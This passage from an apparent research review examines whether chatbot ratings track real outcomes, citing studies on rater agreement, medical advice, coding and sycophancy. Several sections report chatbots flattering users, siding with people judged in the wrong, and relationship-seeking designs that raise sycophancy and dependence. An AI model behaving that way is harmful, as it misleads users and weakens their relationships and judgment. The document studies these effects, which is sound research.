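Agreement was somewhat higher in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), which also covers systems that make recommendations in conversation. The average alpha was 0.44 in a new dataset and 0.33 in an older one.

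Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues spent 90 minutes practising with their rubric before rating any replies. Even so, a single psychiatrist's score had a reliability of only 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised these figures to 0.41 and 0.37. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

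Some of this disagreement was a matter of principle. The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a chatbot made its limits clear. One of them gave 92 percent of the replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More practice wouldn't necessarily settle this dispute, and an average of the two scores represents neither standard.

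Clinicians agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.77, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which tested VERA-MH, a rubric for judging how chatbots respond to signs of suicide risk. Six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company where the researchers also worked, read 90 conversations between chatbots and AI models posing as users. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

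Several things probably made it easier for the clinicians to agree than for the three psychiatrists. The clinicians used a form with 30 defined items instead of giving a general impression, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Many items described specific behaviour that a reader can find in the text, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts. The simulated users also ranged from people at no risk to people in immediate danger, and raters agree more easily about conversations that differ greatly.

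The clinicians still disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This can happen because one serious failure is enough for the worst rating on a question, so clinicians who differ over a single item may give very different ratings.

Bentley and colleagues showed that clinicians can apply a shared definition of unsafe behaviour fairly consistently. Their study had no real users, so they couldn't test whether the behaviour the rubric penalizes is the behaviour that hurts people.

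In one study, people who rated their own exchanges gave nearly the same ratings, on average, as people who rated someone else's. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, had English speakers read a request aloud, which software translated for a Portuguese speaker. About six days later, the English speakers rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would rely on it in real life. About a fifth had dropped out by then, so the researchers asked new people to rate the dropouts' exchanges. After the researchers adjusted for translation quality and other factors, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.009 points on a five-point scale.

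The two groups rated different exchanges, so the result doesn't show that they would agree about any particular one. Two groups can have the same average and disagree about every case. The insiders also had little private experience of the exchanges. They had read a script aloud, couldn't understand the Portuguese, and saw the same evidence as the outsiders about which facts had reached the listener. An outsider can probably stand in for a user when both know almost the same things, as they did here. Maya's case is different because she knows a great deal about her sister that isn't in the transcript.

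### The ceiling that noise sets

Disagreement among readers limits how well their ratings can predict anything else. If the errors in a rating are unrelated to the errors in the outcome, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome).

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they could measure both things without noise. It can't be more than 1, so the expected observed correlation can't be more than the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

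Suppose researchers rate one conversation per user to predict how lonely that user will be a month later, as measured by a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8. If one reader's rating has a reliability of 0.30, the highest correlation they can expect is √(0.30 × 0.8), or about 0.49. Pooling the ratings of about five readers raises the reliability to 0.69 and the highest expected correlation to about 0.74. The table applies the same calculation to other ratings from the film and psychiatry studies.

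| Rating | Reliability | Ceiling if the outcome's reliability is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, one reader | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Satisfaction, about five readers | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| How human the recommender seemed, one reader | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| How human the recommender seemed, about five readers | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Severity of potential harm, one psychiatrist | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Severity of potential harm, three psychiatrists | 0.41 | 0.57 |

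A rating reaches its ceiling only if it would track the outcome perfectly without the noise. If the true correlation between satisfaction and later loneliness were 0.5 in size, researchers should expect to see about 0.25 with one reader and 0.37 with five. We don't know how close harm ratings come to their ceilings, because none of these studies linked transcripts to users' later health.

Each additional reader improves the average rating less than the one before. If one reader's reliability is *R*, the average of *k* readers' ratings has a reliability of *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). Twenty readers, each with a reliability of 0.30, would have a pooled reliability of 0.90, which raises the ceiling to 0.85. Adding more readers could not raise it above 0.89, because the questionnaire is noisy too.

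The ceiling also helps explain why Svikhnushina and Pu's readers and participants agreed so little about individual conversations. If we treat the readers' alpha of 0.11 as the reliability of one reader, the average of three readers has a reliability of about 0.27. Even if the participants' own ratings had no noise, the correlation between the two groups could hardly have exceeded 0.52. The observed correlation was 0.32, about 60 percent of that maximum. So noise in the readers' ratings accounts for much of the disagreement, and more readers per conversation would have reduced it. The rest may reflect real differences in what participants and readers noticed or valued.

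These ceilings apply to predictions about individual conversations and users. A developer who compares two chatbots across hundreds of conversations faces much less noise, but adding readers and conversations won't correct a mistake that most readers share.

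## Do users' own ratings track whether the chatbot helped them?

Users know how a conversation felt, but they may not know whether it helped. The easiest test of their ratings is whether they match results that can be scored at the end of the session, such as whether a program runs. If ratings fail this test, there is little reason to trust them on outcomes that take weeks to appear.

### How expectations affect ratings

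Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether people's opinions of a chatbot depend on what they hear about it beforehand. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first read a page that named the model and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read an accurate page, a third read about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest read about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might believe it was GPT-5.

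Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the tasks, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7.

Before anyone had used a model, people who had read about a stronger one gave it an average of 5.46 for intelligence, compared with 4.79 among people who had read about a weaker one. The averages for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96. Working with the model narrowed these gaps but didn't close them, even though the people with inflated expectations were, on average, using weaker models. This happened because the weakest model in each family could only be described as stronger than it was, and the strongest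 only as weaker.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, as scored by GPT-5, while each step up to a stronger model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. The descriptions did change how people worked. In the phrase-writing task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages than those who expected a weak one, and their entries stayed closer to the chatbot's wording.

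Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted the change in each person's opinion from start to end. The coefficients below can be read like correlations.

| Possible predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at doing the tasks with the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.36 |

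Neither coefficient for quality differs clearly from zero. The gain in confidence was also only weakly correlated with the score for the work (0.21).

There are two reasons to be cautious about the contrast. First, the analysis concerns changes in opinion, which depend on where people started. Someone who expects an excellent chatbot and gets one may rate it highly both times, so the change is zero even though the rating is right. Second, asking whether the model met expectations is nearly the same as asking about that change. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales and came at different times, but the same person answered both within one session.

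The other reason is that the quality scores were noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at about 0.30, and the human raters agreed with one another no better. If only 30 percent of the variation in the scores reflected real quality, a true correlation of 0.5 with people's opinions would appear as 0.27 at most. A moderate link between quality and opinion could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a strong one probably would not have.

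The effect of the descriptions doesn't depend on that analysis. Morabito and colleagues argue that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure voters' expectations. Their experiment is weak evidence for this on Arena, where votes are blind, although some users may recognize a model by its style. It is more relevant to a thumbs up in an ordinary app, where people know which product they are using and have heard claims about it. A company can avoid much of the problem with an A/B test in which users don't know which version they have, because both groups then start with the same expectations on average.

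### Effort and time saved

A chatbot can also produce good work while placing a heavy burden on the user. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (*From Task Success to Productive Success*, 2026) examined whether people's ratings reflect that burden. They used existing sessions in which people and an AI agent planned a trip, analysed a table of data or summarized earlier research on a topic. They also had 42 university students analyse and chart a dataset with GPT-5.1.

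An AI model scored the finished work from 1 to 5. These scores correlated with the researchers' own at 0.68 in the existing sessions and 0.74 in the students' sessions, so they are probably more reliable than the quality scores in the study by Morabito and colleagues. The cost of a session was

cost = tokens the user wrote + 0.5 × tokens the AI wrote,

where tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The AI's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. Among the travel plans with the top quality score, the cheapest took 854 tokens and the most expensive took 60,324, about 70 times as many.

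If ratings captured how productive a session was, people would rate costly sessions lower than lower-cost ones of the same quality. Of six ratings, only satisfaction in the existing sessions clearly followed this pattern. Its correlation with cost was −0.24 after controlling for quality. Four other ratings, including how well people thought the work had turned out, had no clear relationship with cost.

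By contrast, the students' confidence in their results rose with the effort they spent (a correlation of 0.41). Their confidence did not correlate with the quality of their work, and longer sessions tended to produce worse work in this task. Imai and colleagues suggest that people may treat effort as an investment. Students who took longer might also have checked their work more, but these results do not suggest that they had good reason to be more confident.

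None of the six ratings was a good guide to quality either, with the strongest correlation at 0.14. The wording of the question also affects what a rating measures. A company that asked about satisfaction would penalize long sessions, while one that asked about confidence might reward them.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch in programming. In the study, 243 programmers spent 35 minutes on short coding tasks, either without AI or with one of seven models. The AI either suggested code as people typed or answered questions in a chat window. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The table gives the results for the three models tested in both forms. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

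| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Typed suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.19 |

Programmers' preferences among the three models only partly matched how much time each one saved. They liked GPT-3.5 most, and it saved the most time, but they liked CodeLlama-34b least even though it seems to have saved nearly as much. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the time saved with CodeLlama-34b, compared with no AI, could be due to chance. However, programmers who used the chat version of CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 23 percent faster than those who used the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

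The programmers' complaints suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Many said its typed suggestions ignored the rest of their code. The chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. The programmers noticed these annoyances more easily than the time the model saved them.

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them even when asked directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), software developers predicted that AI tools would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. After finishing the work, they still estimated a saving of 20 percent, but they had been 19 percent slower with AI. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the developers misjudged the saving because, although they could see whether their code worked, they couldn't see how long the same task would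 have taken without AI, and better tools don't change that.

### A randomized study of medical advice

Errors matter more in medicine, where a false belief can lead someone to stay at home during an emergency. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make such decisions. The study had 1,298 participants in the UK.

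Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was the right response to each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

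The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2 percent.

The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if 33 percent of chatbot users named one, about 46 percent of the control group would have.

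Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, though in seven of these the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

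Users' final answers also left out relevant information that the chatbots had given them. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 39 percent were relevant, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

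This study tests static evaluation, which judges a model by its answers to fixed questions, and not preference ratings. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions poorly predicted how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80 percent of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right. AI models that played the patients were no substitute for people either, because they did better than the human participants and often did poorly on different scenarios.

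The results still suggest a problem with third-party ratings. A doctor who reads a transcript and finds the right condition in it might reasonably approve the chatbot's advice, even though in many of these conversations the user would then leave that condition out of their answer.

A survey after the tasks comes closer to testing users' own opinions. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although their decisions had been no better. Users of the other two models were no more willing than the control group. GPT-4o users may have valued something else, such as convenience, but their recommendations were not a sign that it had improved their decisions.

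However, participants tended to be more confident in their choice of response when it was right, so they had some sense of their own accuracy, even if they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had improved it. These findings come from imagined illnesses and models available in 2024. Bean and colleagues point out that real patients would feel more urgency and stress, and that it is unclear whether better models would close the gap between the information a model has and what its users learn from it.

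### When users can judge for themselves

Ratings seem most likely to reflect outcomes when people get quick feedback, can check the answer, and know enough about the subject to interpret what they find. The evidence is stronger for the first two conditions than for the third.

Programmers get quick feedback because they can run the code. Mozannar and colleagues found that accepting a suggestion was a poor sign of its value, partly because programmers often accept code just to look at it and then delete it. They therefore checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. This was more informative than acceptance alone, as code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in time saved.

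Arena's usual format doesn't let voters run code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they can only read it. Its website runs programs written by two unnamed models and lets users try both before voting. When the researchers showed AI judges the results of running the code, most of the judges agreed more closely with users' votes. The researchers didn't measure how much running the code improved users' own judgments, though people probably can't compare two games without playing them.

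People who can't check whether a conversation succeeded can agree about it and still be wrong. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied simulated customer service for shops and airlines, with AI models playing the customers. The main test of success was whether the company's database was correct at the end. Three people rated how satisfying 150 of the conversations were, without knowing which had succeeded. Their agreement was much higher than in most studies of transcript readers, with an alpha of 0.79. Yet 57.5 percent of the conversations they found satisfying had failed, nearly the same as the failure rate for all 150, which was 57.3 percent.

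An AI judge did better when it could see the customer's goal and the chatbot's actions, and was told to consider whether the chatbot had solved the problem. Of the conversations it approved, 20 percent had failed, compared with 40 percent of all the conversations it judged. Bodhwani and colleagues credit its access to evidence. But the people had rated satisfaction and other impressions, so the improvement may have come from the evidence, the different question, or both.

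The raters in that study were outsiders, and the customers weren't real. A real customer would discover the failure when the refund didn't arrive, possibly after giving a rating. Bodhwani and colleagues also examined maths tutoring, where 39 percent of the conversations that people rated 8 or more out of 10 had ended with a wrong answer. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that a student reached the right answer, but ratings could still be useful, because lower-rated conversations may have gone wrong even more often.

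The judge that could see the chatbots' actions ranked 25 versions of AI models in close to the same order as their actual success, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. But when two versions had similar success rates, it preferred the worse one 31 percent of the time.

The evidence on expertise is less direct. The participants in the medical study were members of the public, who had difficulty choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. A doctor would presumably have chosen better. Experience with chatbots is different from expertise in the subject, and Morabito and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were no less affected by the descriptions than other people. The software developers had plenty of relevant expertise, but it didn't help them estimate how much time AI had saved.

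If Maya asks a chatbot for help with her household budget, she can add up the figures herself before she rates the answer. If she asks whether to keep ignoring her sister's calls, she can draw on a lifetime of knowing her sister to judge the advice, but she may rate it before anything has happened that could show it was wrong.

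## Do the effects of flattery found in vignettes and single chats last for weeks?

A chatbot that tells Maya she has been patient long enough and owes her sister nothing may be sycophantic, meaning that it affirms or flatters her more than is warranted. Researchers have studied how such replies affect people in imagined quarrels, in single conversations about real quarrels, and over three weeks of repeated use. Comparing the results shows how well the shorter studies predict the effects of repeated use.

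### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The detailed results suggest that this means 49 percentage points, which is a larger gap than a 49 percent relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39 percent of the replies that took a clear side, while the models did so in about 87 percent. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of Reddit posts where the community judged that the writer had behaved badly.

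*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, left out 57 to 86 percent of each model's replies to the general requests because those replies took no clear side. When the researchers counted every reply, nearly all the models still endorsed users more often than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

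### The same flattery in a vignette and a live chat

A high rate of flattery is harmful only if flattery changes what people think or do. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it does in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first, 804 people read about one of four quarrels taken from Reddit and imagined being the person who had posted it. In one quarrel, someone shares news of a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four. Participants then read an AI reply that either affirmed or criticized what the poster had done.

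Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour was and how far they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of the last three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI. A second vignette experiment, with 801 people, used a similar procedure but told some participants that a person had written the reply.

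In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own past with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares this live chat with the first vignette experiment. Each figure is the average rating from people who got the flattering AI minus the average from people who got the critical one.

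| Outcome | Vignette | Live chat | Live effect as a share of vignette effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 | 51% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 | 34% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.42 | +0.46 | 110% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +0.54 | +0.61 | 113% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.27 | +0.43 | 159% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.29 | +0.45 | 155% |

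The vignettes correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all six outcomes. But flattery's effect on people's belief that they were right was twice as large in the vignettes as in the live chats, and its effect on their willingness to make amends was three times as large. The second vignette experiment came closer, with effects of +1.53 and −1.03, but these were still much larger than the live effects. The vignettes did not exaggerate how much flattery improves people's opinion of the AI.

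This contrast depends partly on how the replies were written. The vignette figures are averages over two styles, one neutral and one like a close friend's. With the neutral style alone, flattery raised the quality rating by 0.64 and the intention to return by 0.83. Compared with the neutral-style vignettes, the live chat's effects on these two measures were about a quarter smaller, but its effect on willingness to repair was still more than 60 percent smaller.

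The percentages and differences that Cheng and colleagues report imply that people whom the AI flattered rated their own rightness at about 5.3 in the vignette and 5.2 in the live chat. People whom the AI criticized rated it at about 3.3 in the vignette and 4.2 in the live chat. The vignettes therefore seem to have exaggerated how readily people accept criticism. It is easier to agree that an imagined self behaved badly at Christmas than to admit, as Maya would have to, that you were unfair to your own sister.

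However, the two experiments differed in more than realism. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels with fairly low stakes, such as one over not inviting a sibling to a small party. Criticism may have been less convincing in those cases. Some of the quarrels may also have ended long before the chat, leaving nothing to repair, and live participants had eight turns to argue back. Any of these differences could have contributed to the smaller effects, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap came from asking people to imagine a quarrel.

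Both designs compare flattery with criticism, so neither shows what would have happened without the AI. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. When they checked how ordinary chatbots would have answered in the live conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering version did. The one-point difference in how right people felt is therefore roughly the gap between talking to a typical 2025 chatbot and talking to an unusually critical one. People who had talked to no chatbot might have felt just as justified as those who were flattered.

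Most of the outcomes are also opinions and intentions. The closest to behaviour is a message that participants in the vignettes wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattery. But the other person was imaginary, and participants didn't have to send the message.

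In real quarrels, flattery lowered willingness to repair by about 0.26 standard deviations, as estimated from the published confidence interval. If behaviour changes by a third to two-thirds as much as intentions, as in the health studies that Conner and Norman summarize, attempts at repair would fall by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. An effect that small would be hard to notice in any one person, but it could matter across millions of users.

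### Ratings can change while the influence stays the same

Researchers have tried three ways of making people trust a chatbot less, and in each case people's opinions of the AI changed more clearly than its influence on them did. People's opinion of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

In the second vignette experiment, people who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality about 0.6 points higher, and trusted the writer's morals about 1.1 points more, than people who believed an AI had written it. Yet the flattery affected both groups' judgments of the quarrel about equally. The first experiment, which varied the reply's style, gave a similar result. Compared with criticism in the same style, flattery raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the style was neutral but hardly at all when it was friendly. The style made no detectable difference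 to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third test, in which 2,610 people talked to the flattering chatbot from the earlier live experiment about a real quarrel. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

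The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the intention to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not clearly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. They also did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through these feelings.

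The labels' effects on perception and influence differ less than the paper's title implies. The stronger labels reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for perceived objectivity. The reductions in belief could be due to chance, but the true reductions could also be as large as 0.2. The evidence on willingness to repair is firmer. The most detailed label had an effect of −0.01, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.1. So the labels may have slightly reduced people's belief that they were right, but probably did very little for their willingness to repair.

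Opinions of the adviser were also of some use. In the second vignette experiment, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers didn't randomly assign this belief, so it may not have caused the larger effect; people who are easily persuaded may also be quick to call an adviser objective. But a high rating for objectivity might still help identify who is most susceptible. If Maya describes the chatbot as fair, she may be more at risk than if she describes it as kind.

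### Three weeks of flattering advice

Several of the same researchers, including Ibrahim and Cheng, ran five more experiments between January and April 2026. Four compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot had no instructions to take a side, and a second AI step removed any validating language from its replies. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of flattery.

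The most important of the five was a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week of at least seven turns each. They talked about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering in their own lives, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

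The flattering chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions by 0.20 standard deviations. It also narrowed, by 0.19 standard deviations, the gap between how likely people were to seek personal advice from close friends and family and how likely they were to seek it from the AI. By the end, they were nearly as likely to ask the AI. The researchers detected no change in how much time people spent with others or in their intellectual humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong). They also detected no difference in emotional well-being between people who used the flattering chatbot and those who used the other two.

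An effect of 0.20 is small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than one from the comparison group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Since people didn't detectably spend less time with others, the difference seems to come from how they experienced that time. Perhaps people who get used to a chatbot that never interrupts or disagrees are more disappointed when a friend does.

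There is more reason for caution about the satisfaction result because, unlike the preference for AI advice, it was not one of the trial's four primary outcomes. Researchers who measure many secondary outcomes are more likely to find some effects by chance. Both results also rely on self-reports. They most likely compare the flattering chatbot only with another chatbot, because the researchers measured these outcomes weekly and the people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. If so, the results don't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

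The trial probably doesn't match ordinary use either. The researchers picked topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the average conversation carried more risk than one about recipes or spreadsheets. On the other hand, participants had 12 conversations, fewer than a nightly user would have, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects grow or level off. About 84 percent of the people with a chatbot completed every session, and dropout did not differ clearly between the versions, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

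A shorter experiment by the same team did point toward the three-week result. Each of 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. After one conversation with the flattering version, people expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand them. This single-session measure gave an early sign of trouble, but it concerned a person in the user's life. A standard rating of the chatbot would have been higher for the flattering version, because people found it more supportive.

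Feeling supported in a conversation doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit. In a two-week University of British Columbia study, described in the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a highly supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The study doesn't test flattery directly, since a supportive chatbot need not flatter, but it does show that even a chatbot designed to be warm may do little for loneliness.

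### What people say they want and what they choose

Two of the five experiments concern what people want from an AI. In one, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. The researchers asked some of them how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and asked the others the same about an AI. People associated emotional support and reassurance about their own worth mainly with friends and family. From these answers alone, a developer might conclude that a chatbot should offer information and leave comforting to friends and family.

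In the other experiment, 500 people tried the flattering, neutral and challenging versions for three turns each, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering version got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The order in which people tried the versions made no detectable difference.

The reasons people gave help explain the mismatch. Those who chose the flattering version were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective. Votes for the flattering chatbot therefore mostly reflected feeling understood, so it would be a mistake for an evaluation to use them as a measure of good advice.

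The two experiments asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that anyone acted against their own stated wishes. Someone can think comfort matters more from a friend and still enjoy it from a chatbot. The choice was also a stated preference, although people made it after trying all three versions. Maya could sincerely say she wants an outside view of the quarrel, then pick the chatbot that takes her side because she feels it understands how much the forgotten birthday hurt.

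### Which findings carried over

The appeal of flattery seems to last beyond the novelty of a first chat. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, flattery increased people's intention to return to the AI by 13 percent, and in the three-week trial it made people more inclined to seek the AI's advice instead of a friend's. The two measures differ, and both rely on what people say they would do. The early sign that flattery makes close relationships seem like harder work also fits the later drop in social satisfaction.

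It is less clear whether the effect on overconfidence lasts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people and four political topics, in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. The three-week trial did not detect a drop in general humility. These results don't contradict each other, because someone can become too sure of one political opinion without becoming less humble overall. But a narrow change after one conversation is weak evidence of a broad change in character later.

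Flattery also did not make people harsher toward the other person in every respect. In an additional study of 1,099 people, the team that ran the three-week trial found no increase in how much people blamed the other person. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which asked people whether their own behaviour was right. Maya may become surer that she is entitled to ignore the calls without thinking any worse of her sister. Higher ratings of one's own rightness therefore don't show that flattery also breeds hostility.

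The trial's main outcomes did not include whether people felt they were right in a particular quarrel or were willing to repair the relationship, which matter most to Maya's sister. The evidence on both therefore still comes from answers people gave immediately after a single reply or conversation. The effect might fade within days, once Maya misses her sister or a friend tells her she is being unfair. It might also grow if she goes back to the chatbot each time she has doubts. In an experiment, researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking both sisters a month later whether they had spoken.

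These studies also do little to help predict who will come to harm. In the three-week trial, the effects on the main outcomes did not differ detectably by the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness, or their prior trust in AI advice. Effects also appeared across many kinds of people in the vignettes and live chats. This suggests that flattery affects more than an obviously vulnerable minority, but detecting differences between groups takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

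## Does the appeal of a first conversation predict the effects of a month of use?

Besides flattering people, a chatbot can win them over by acting like a companion that makes jokes, describes its feelings and asks about their family. People may find such a chatbot delightful the first time, which is when raters usually judge it. Researchers have to follow people for weeks to learn whether the delight lasts and whether users are better off for it.

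Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to continue it. People usually want what they like, but a gambler can keep playing a machine that stopped being fun long ago. If the same thing happened to Maya, she would rate each chat a little lower than the last and still find the chatbot harder to give up.

### Varying how hard a chatbot tries to be a friend

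The most direct test so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It concerns relationship-seeking AI, meaning chatbots that present themselves as social beings and try to bond with the user. They joke, simulate emotion, claim to have had personal experiences and gradually confide in the user.

The researchers made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they did this. Instead of giving the model written instructions, they changed its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. At one stage of the computation they added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, multiplied by a dose λ:

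new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers fitted the vector using about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted it until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. At λ = 1 the model was very friendly, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

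Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them in conversation. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" changed the friendliness of instructed chatbots by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but changed that of strongly steered versions by less than 0.25 points. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering strength, λ, rose and that its replies stayed coherent.

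The vector also changed sycophancy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the main trial used. People who got a friendlier version probably also got more flattery, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

In the trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions. They also randomly assigned the topic, which was either the person's emotional and personal life or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91 percent of those who started reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

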